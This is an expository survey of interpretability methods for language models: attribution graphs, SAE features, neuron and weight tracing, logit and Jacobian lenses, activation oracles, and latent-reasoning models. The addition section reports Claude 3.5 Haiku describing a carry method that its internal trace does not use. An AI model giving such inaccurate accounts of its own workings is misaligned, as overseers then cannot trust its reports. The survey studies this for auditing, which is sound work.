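In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The attribution graph has two main routes:

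Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

Features for the word "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The Texas features and the capitals group also raise the score of "Austin" directly, and a shortcut runs from the Dallas features to the Austin ones without passing through the Texas features. The graph thus contains both two-step reasoning and something like a memorised association.

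The labels are simpler than the features. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, and the legal part has no obvious use here. A late feature becomes active when "Austin" is likely but lowers that word's score, perhaps to moderate the model's confidence.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas and "say Austin" features weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
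| Suppress "capital" | The "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and Texas hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last experiment, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital. But an edit can produce an answer by a route the model would not have used by itself, as the experiments on moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome showed. The suppression experiments guard against this because they weaken a step the model was already taking, and the steps after it weaken too. Together the tests are good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, but they don't show how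 much of Austin's lead came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its graph split into two routes. Along one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. Along the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combined the two and answered 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

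Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it does not match the trace. The researchers repeated the trace on the longer conversation and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process, so neither ability needs access to the other.

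The features for pairs such as "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" exist because of a limit on what one feature can compute. Before its threshold, a feature's input at the equals sign is a sum of one part from each number, p(x) + q(y). For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two inputs total p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3), and for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 they have the same total. If the feature is active for both of the first two problems, it must therefore be active for at least one of the others, whose answers are 4 and 6. This means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the pair features provide an intermediate step, like entries in a memorised addition table.

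Interventions supported the separation into two routes. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 for the ones digit and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account of the ones digit is at best approximately right.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, including in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and its 36th in 1995, and the model seemed to be adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

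Ameisen and colleagues first labelled this feature "the sum ends in 5", based on ordinary text in which it was active. They noticed the mistake after running all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. Most subjects do not allow such a check, and the researchers expect labels for subjects like refusals to be worse.

### Where the traces stop

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even those cases explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas graph shows that a readable trace is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one for any given decision.

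Frozen attention causes some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the letter B but omits how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to show which feature interactions produce attention patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses the same problem without a replacement model, by identifying the signals that make a head attend to a particular token.

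Error terms can also hide the computation a researcher wants to trace. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model still refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. The transcoder had learned from more ordinary text. This is a serious weakness for auditing, which often concerns unusual prompts.

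A graph of active features also doesn't show when a decision depends on a feature staying inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher may need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, which are hard to pick out among tens of millions of other inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

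The transcoder may also reach the right activations by a different method from the model's. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which is easier to read. But the longer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and if the model itself does this, the shorter graph misrepresents it. Ameisen and colleagues tested agreement more generally by disturbing activations in both the original model and the substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

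Each graph applies to one prompt, because it uses that prompt's attention patterns and errors. How much carries over to other prompts varies. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew similar diagrams for all three. Of the 27 features in the shared, multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

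The transcoder's fixed weights could in principle give a single graph that covers every prompt. However, like a model's own weights, they contain misleading connections between features that are never active together. Weighting connections by how often their features are active together removes many of these, but it also removes real connections in which one feature always switches another off, since those two are never active together either.

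Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method in joint work introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

### The case against learned features

A trace through learned features has the same faults they do. One is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Grouping them by hand fixes the diagram, but the result then depends on who does the grouping.

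Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover, which can leave a feature for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The penalty on activity encourages this, because one active New York feature that includes the general meaning incurs a smaller penalty than a New York feature plus a city feature. A reader who saw no city feature in a trace about New York might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented New York as a city.

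The features can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both. Two SAEs can describe the same activations well using different features, so a feature's presence in a trace is weak evidence that the model itself uses it as a unit.

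Practical results have also been discouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple linear probes were better than SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it made SAE research a lower priority as a result. Arora and colleagues cite other comparisons in which methods trained on labelled examples often did better. SAEs can still be useful for exploration, because they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a probe needs someone to name the concept and supply examples. But these results weaken the hope that SAEs had found the model's own variables, because those variables should have made detection easier.

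### Tracing through neurons

Learned features would be worth using despite these drawbacks if neurons gave much longer traces, and earlier comparisons suggested they did. Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons used the wrong numbers and a poor method of ranking them.

In the down projection, an MLP block forms the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … from its neurons' activations. Earlier circuit studies treated the entries of this sum as "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum has 4,096 entries, each mixing contributions from 14,336 neurons, so preserving the effect of even one neuron can require keeping thousands of entries. The activations before the down projection are not yet mixed, and the activation function acts on each one separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual activations. Using these activations instead of the sum's entries made the circuits about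 100 times smaller.

The smaller gap that remained between neurons and SAE features came from how they were ranked. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the real one. It averages the slope of the output over the steps and multiplies by the total change. The method needs one backward pass through the network per step (ten in this study) and can be noisy in deep models. Its replacement, RelP, needs only one pass. Like an attribution graph, RelP treats attention patterns and rescaling denominators as constants. It also holds part of each neuron's activation function constant.

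RelP needs a correction because each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. Suppose the numbers are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. Scaling the residual stream up by 1 percent raises each number by 1 percent and the product by about 2 percent. Multiplying slope by input therefore gives 12, twice the true value. RelP halves the slope at each such product so that the contributions add up to the right total.

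The main test was subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The parents" should continue with "are" or "is". The score m is the right verb's logit minus the wrong one's, and

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit under study is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit removed and the rest left running, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. About 200 neurons came close to both, as few as the SAE features needed. Neurons also remained competitive with SAEs in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

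Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons on every measure they tried. The two results are compatible because Ameisen and colleagues discarded neurons based on activation strength rather than influence on the answer. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had run the full tracing method with neurons in place of the transcoder. Their main test covers only one simple grammatical task, and listing the neurons is easier than connecting them. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80 percent faithfulness.

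They also repeated the Dallas trace in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku in size, maker and training. The method selected 257 neurons, after they excluded 12 that were active on everything. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

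This strongly supports the two-step account, since a different model and different units gave the same result. But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of those selected, and people chose them because they were readable. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. On the Dallas question, many of the groups labelled as being about other states and their capitals hardly affected the output. Changing the group labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5 percent, while changing "capital city first token" made "Texas" the answer, at 93.4 percent.

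Understanding a neuron trace also depends on how the neurons are labelled. Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that influenced additions with a particular last digit, and found one in layer 21 that picked out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly. Its automatically generated label was about the word "and" before lists. The label of another neuron, for sums ending in 7, was about years in texts on US presidents. Someone reading the trace with only those labels would not have recognised the arithmetic.

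### Tracing through weights

Activations show what a network computed on particular inputs, while the weights determine what it will compute on any input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to divide the weights into parts with separate jobs. If this works, the parts belong to the original network, so researchers don't need to check whether a substitute reaches its answers in the same way. They could also edit a part with some idea of what would change.

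Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Given an input x, the first piece computes V₁ · x and outputs U₁ multiplied by the result, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the total exactly equal to the original weights.

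Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so training has to select a useful one. It favours pieces that matter on few inputs, and decompositions that need few pieces at a time. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, switching the piece off, wholly or partly, should not change the output. This has to hold for every combination of unnecessary pieces.

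The last condition matters most. Suppose two pieces contribute 2 and −2 to an output. Switching off both changes nothing, so a search for the smallest sufficient set would discard them. But switching off only one changes the output by 2, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as necessary. They can't try every combination, so they sample some at random and use an optimisation procedure, which they call adversarial ablation, to look for the most damaging ones.

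They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Allowing up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders on the same model kept splitting their features. The method also worked on attention, where individual pieces usually spread over several heads. For example, one pair of pieces made most of the heads in a layer attend to recent tokens.

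The decomposition is far from exact. Running only the pieces estimated to be necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. Adversarially chosen ablations left the output recognisable after 20 steps of optimisation but destroyed it after 160.

The interactive version of the paper traces the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six pieces were enough to reproduce the prediction, and with only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of them carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two signalled that an object pronoun might follow the verb. Under adversarial ablation of everything except these six, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph that kept it at 0.443 under the same test needed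 150 pieces.

The six-piece graph is the more appealing explanation and is partly right, since it also gave "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But it includes only parts that promote the answer and omits those that suppress other answers. Its score was higher than the full model's, which should have been a warning. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects a large fraction of published circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it at once, in one fixed way. This makes components that cancel each other look irrelevant.

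Arora and colleagues tested their 200 neurons in that way, setting every other neuron to its average. Their completeness score shows that the preference for the right verb largely disappears without those neurons. It doesn't show that the preference would survive if the other neurons varied freely. Part of the difference may arise because the 200 neurons only have to account for the gap between two forms of a verb, while the 150 pieces have to keep "her" ahead of every other token.

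The adversarial standard is also open to dispute. The most damaging combination of ablations may put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, and Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. A researcher who wants to know what happened on an ordinary prompt could reasonably accept a weaker test than a researcher who wants to edit the weights and predict the result.

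## Translating internal activity into words

A trace shows how the parts of a network influenced one another, but someone still has to name the parts, and many prompts yield no readable trace. A less demanding approach is to describe in words what the network is representing at a given moment, without explaining the mechanism. Every language model already has a way to turn a vector into words, because its last step converts the final residual stream into a score for each token.

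### The logit lens

The logit lens applies this last step early. It takes the residual stream h from a middle layer and computes

logits = W_U · norm(h)

where norm is the model's final rescaling and each row of the matrix W_U is the vector for one token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Layers only add to the stream, so a half-finished sum may already favour the words that the finished one will favour.

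In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on recognising Mars. The lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 percent of the model's depth.

The early layers are hard to read because W_U fits the way the last layer represents information in the stream, and earlier layers may represent it differently. Suppose the stream has two numbers, p and q, and the model's score for "spider" is q. An early layer writes the concept as p = 1 and q = 0, and a later layer adds 0.8p to q. The final score is 0.8, but the logit lens gives 0 when applied before the later layer.

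Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) say in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens is often brittle. Their tuned lens adds a correction at each layer, a linear map plus a constant, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. However, the correction can itself learn to predict the answer. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the depth onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant, which is the same for every input.

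### Deriving the Jacobian lens

In the two-number example, a small increase in p raises the final score at a rate of 0.8. This slope reveals what the logit lens missed. A Jacobian is a table of such slopes, with one entry for each pair of an early number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one Jacobian per layer and average it:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every text position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then ranks all tokens by W_U · norm(Jh). If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

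Averaging a direction's effects across prompts separates what the direction stands for from how one prompt uses it. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, and strengthening a direction raises the score of "8" by 2 and the score of "spider" by 1. On three other prompts, about silk, diet and phobias, it raises the score of "spider" by 1 and doesn't change the score of "8". The first prompt alone would give the direction the label "8", but the average increase over all four prompts is 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "8", so the label becomes "spider".

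Later positions matter because a model often looks up facts before it needs them. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. He also notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position only slightly outperform the logit lens on the measurements in Anthropic's paper.

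Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the step most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. Ten prompts were enough to calculate a J-lens that outperformed both older methods. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

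### Swapping one word for another

Like a linear probe, a readout can find information that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore edited the activations. Each token has a J-lens vector, and they measured how much of two tokens' vectors an activation contained, then swapped the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", while the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

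Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answered "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might work only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. The two edits should have taken effect at the same depth if they worked in the same way, but swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude. In his replication on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy and the vectors for pairs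 such as France and Paris were too closely related. The evidence for this kind of reasoning step is therefore much stronger in Claude than in any model whose internals outsiders can inspect.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts. To test whether the J-space part of an activation has special influence, they made a vector for each intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step. Only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance was in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6 percent.

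### One edit, many questions

Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal activity changed its answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the answers all draw on one shared representation, because a single edit could have changed only one answer if each had its own.

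Swaps succeeded less often over a wider range of subjects. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and 12 swaps per question. The expected answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 percent. When they doubled the amount subtracted and added, the expected answer came first in 101 trials, or 53 percent. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail where the original word was only weakly present in the readout, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

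Another experiment used passages in Spanish, with the language never named. The swap replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
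| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* describes this as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence did not show which route the model was using. The experiment also left the passage unedited, so attention could still have carried information about the language from there to the continuation. The result therefore shows that writing Spanish did not depend on the edited copy, but the model may still have needed a similar copy elsewhere.

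A task about line lengths gives clearer evidence of processing that the lens cannot detect. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". A swap from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

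### Removing the strongest words

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed for answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions, and the model remained fluent. Performance on mathematics problems fell far less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held results the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

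Performance on translation, summaries and sonnets also fell sharply, to below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic" and suggest that independence from the J-space could define the term. If it does, automatic tasks survive by definition, and their survival cannot count as evidence. The real test would be to predict which tasks will need the J-space, which they admit they cannot yet do.

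The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The theory led them to look for signs of broadcasting in the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output vectors of individual neurons about as much as random ones. Labelling neurons one at a time could therefore miss a format that many of them share, even if every label were correct.

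### What the lens leaves out

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active. Together they explain at most about 10 percent of the activations' variance beyond what an equal number of random directions would. Variance depends on squared length, so even a component with a tenth of a vector's squared length is nearly a third as long as the vector. Still, most of the activity lies outside the J-space, and much of that seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping.

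The number of separate ideas is probably well below 25. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, and their colleagues suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that several words may describe one object or scene. Experiments with 80-word lists support this. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words already read at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. A reader who took every word as a separate thought would wrongly conclude that the model remembered words it had not yet read.

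The J-lens also can't show a concept's full name unless that name is a single token. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages written to lead up to each word. When they used this extension to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer for the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. However, the extension is less causal than the J-lens and sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

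Even a complete list of words would not show how they fit together. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out what the model is representing about them. Chalmers wants his thought logs to fill that gap with whole propositions. Some readouts make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it.

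### Improvements and failed replications

*R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* reduces the noise by changing how errors spread during the backward calculation of the slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include this change in their J++ lens, which they released in October. The original lens gives every text position equal weight, and some positions contribute very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

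Filtering makes a readout cleaner, but it cannot recover a concept that has no single-token name, or a line length that the model uses but does not make available for verbal output.

Outside tests of the original J-lens have had mixed results. Nanda's group reproduced the multilingual results in Qwen and found that swaps weakly affected what the model reported, but its tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or a weaker model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 text sequences instead of 30. Too little text probably doesn't explain the result, since ten prompts were enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small models may simply have less of this structure, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues left open. Nanda believes that models have a working memory of this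 kind and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He expects many false positives and would use the readouts to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

### Models that describe activations

A ranked list of words is easy to produce but crude. Other methods train a language model to describe an activation in sentences. An activation oracle receives an activation and a question about it, such as what topic the text concerns. Researchers train it on questions with known answers and test it on new ones.

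A natural language autoencoder needs no such answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation x into a passage of text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation x̂. Training rewards the pair for making x̂ close to x. The usual score is the share of variance recovered,

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If the squared error averages 3 and the activations' squared distance from their average is 10, the score is 0.7.

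Neither score guarantees that the sentences are true. An oracle can give a correct answer that the model under study had not reached. If an activation represents only "spider" and "legs", an oracle could fill in the number of legs from its own training and report that the model had represented the number eight. The tuned lens has the same problem, but it is worse with an oracle, which is a capable language model with information of its own.

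The two models in an autoencoder, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, can adapt to each other in a way that hides errors. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the author is nervous" whenever a text is about law, and the reconstructor learns to turn that sentence into the activation for legal text. The reconstruction will be good even though the description is false. A verbaliser can also add plausible details to a true description without lowering the reconstruction score, if the reconstructor ignores them.

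Gurnee and colleagues tried to limit this in an "oracle lens" for Claude Haiku 4.5. They first trained the reconstructor to turn phrases into the corresponding vectors, then kept it fixed while the oracle learned to choose phrases. The reconstructor therefore couldn't adapt to a private code in the oracle's phrases. For a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. But the oracle lens recovered on average only 31 percent of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the activations' directions. Natural language autoencoders recover considerably more. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the oracle lens may extract only what is in the workspace. The score alone doesn't show whether an autoencoder scores higher because its description is fuller or because it uses more private code.

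Changing the activation is a better check. If the description is that the model has identified a spider, replacing the spider component of the activation with an ant component should change both the description and the model's answer. If the description stays the same, it probably came from something else in the activation or from the describing model itself.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. After reading the prompt, such a model feeds its last hidden vector back in as though it were the next token, and repeats this several times before answering. Researchers have decoded these "latent thoughts" and found patterns that look like reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether those patterns cause the model's answers.

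The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 small on two tasks, following links through a graph and solving arithmetic word problems. One design, Coconut, gradually replaces written reasoning with hidden vectors during training. Another, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into such vectors. The most important control, pause-as-thought, has the same training stages as Coconut, but instead of having hidden vectors fed back into it, it receives the same learned "thought" tokens for every problem.

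On the graph task, earlier researchers saw Coconut's probabilities spread over several possible routes and then concentrate on those that reached the target. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time. Pause-as-thought, which doesn't feed vectors back into the model, produced the same pattern. When Aswal and colleagues kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore depends on the training schedule rather than on the feedback.

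They then removed the hidden vectors, or the thought tokens, and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph task, intact | Graph task, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

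Coconut's apparent search made almost no difference to its answers on the graph task. Self-repair can hide the effect of a removal, so Aswal and colleagues also copied the original problem's hidden vectors into a run on a different problem. This did nothing to restore the original answer on the graph task. On arithmetic, copying all the vectors together restored more of the original answer than copying the prompt's activations, for both Coconut and CODI.

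The arithmetic vectors thus influence the answers, but the readable pattern is a poor guide to how much. The logit lens recovered correct intermediate results more often from pause-as-thought's positions than from CODI's, yet removing those positions lowered pause-as-thought's accuracy by 5 percentage points and CODI's by 16. Aswal and colleagues found that the influence was concentrated in a few directions, which they located by measuring how sensitive the model's error was to changes in each. Lenses may become less useful as developers train such models for longer, because the hidden vectors could, as Nanda warns, drift away from directions that correspond to human language.

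## Testing explanations against known mechanisms and human predictions

Removing Coconut's hidden vectors left its answers unchanged, although the vectors had looked like a search. Such mistakes are easy to make when nobody knows how the system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console.

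### A chip with every transistor recorded

Other engineers had already photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

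In the recordings, a few transistors switched on most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, as a cell in an animal's visual system might. But the chip's design shows that the examples Jonas and Kording picked out had no direct connection with brightness. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Both findings were correct, but a reader could not have learned from them that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an adder, which is how an engineering student would explain it.

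They also forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. The remaining 45 percent or so made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and the games happen to need different ones while starting up, so a transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* isn't specialized for that game. Forcing transistors off instead of on might have broken different games, so the counts depend on the replacement state, as they do with ablation in a neural network.

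The analogy between the chip and a trained network is weak in one respect. The chip plays *Donkey Kong* by running a program stored outside it, and engineers finished the chip years before anyone wrote the game, so no transistor could have specialised in it. Training adjusts a network's weights to its task, which gives neurons a chance to specialise. The failure on the chip is therefore poor evidence that neurons can't be understood one at a time, but better evidence that a method can find real patterns and causes without explaining how the system works. In most other ways the chip should have been the easier case, because it has few parts, one type of transistor, no randomness and a tidy design.

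Jonas and Kording suggest three improvements. If experimenters controlled exactly which code the chip was running, they could tie each removal to one operation. If they already suspected that the chip contained adders, they could look for them. With better methods of data analysis, they could also search explicitly for a hierarchy in which transistors make up logic gates and gates make up adders. Interpretability researchers already control the task in a similar way when they compare prompts that differ only in a name.

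### Networks built to follow a known algorithm

A neural network with a known algorithm makes a closer test than a chip. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network stores a 1 for each x and a 0 for any other token. One attention head attends equally to every position up to the current one, so it outputs the average of those values. For "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method for finding circuits should pick out that head and the component that marks each x.

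Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, because the compiler gives each variable its own place and leaves most connections at zero. An explanation method could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on an ordinary model. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues trained the networks in InterpBench, their 2024 benchmark, to follow a chosen algorithm.

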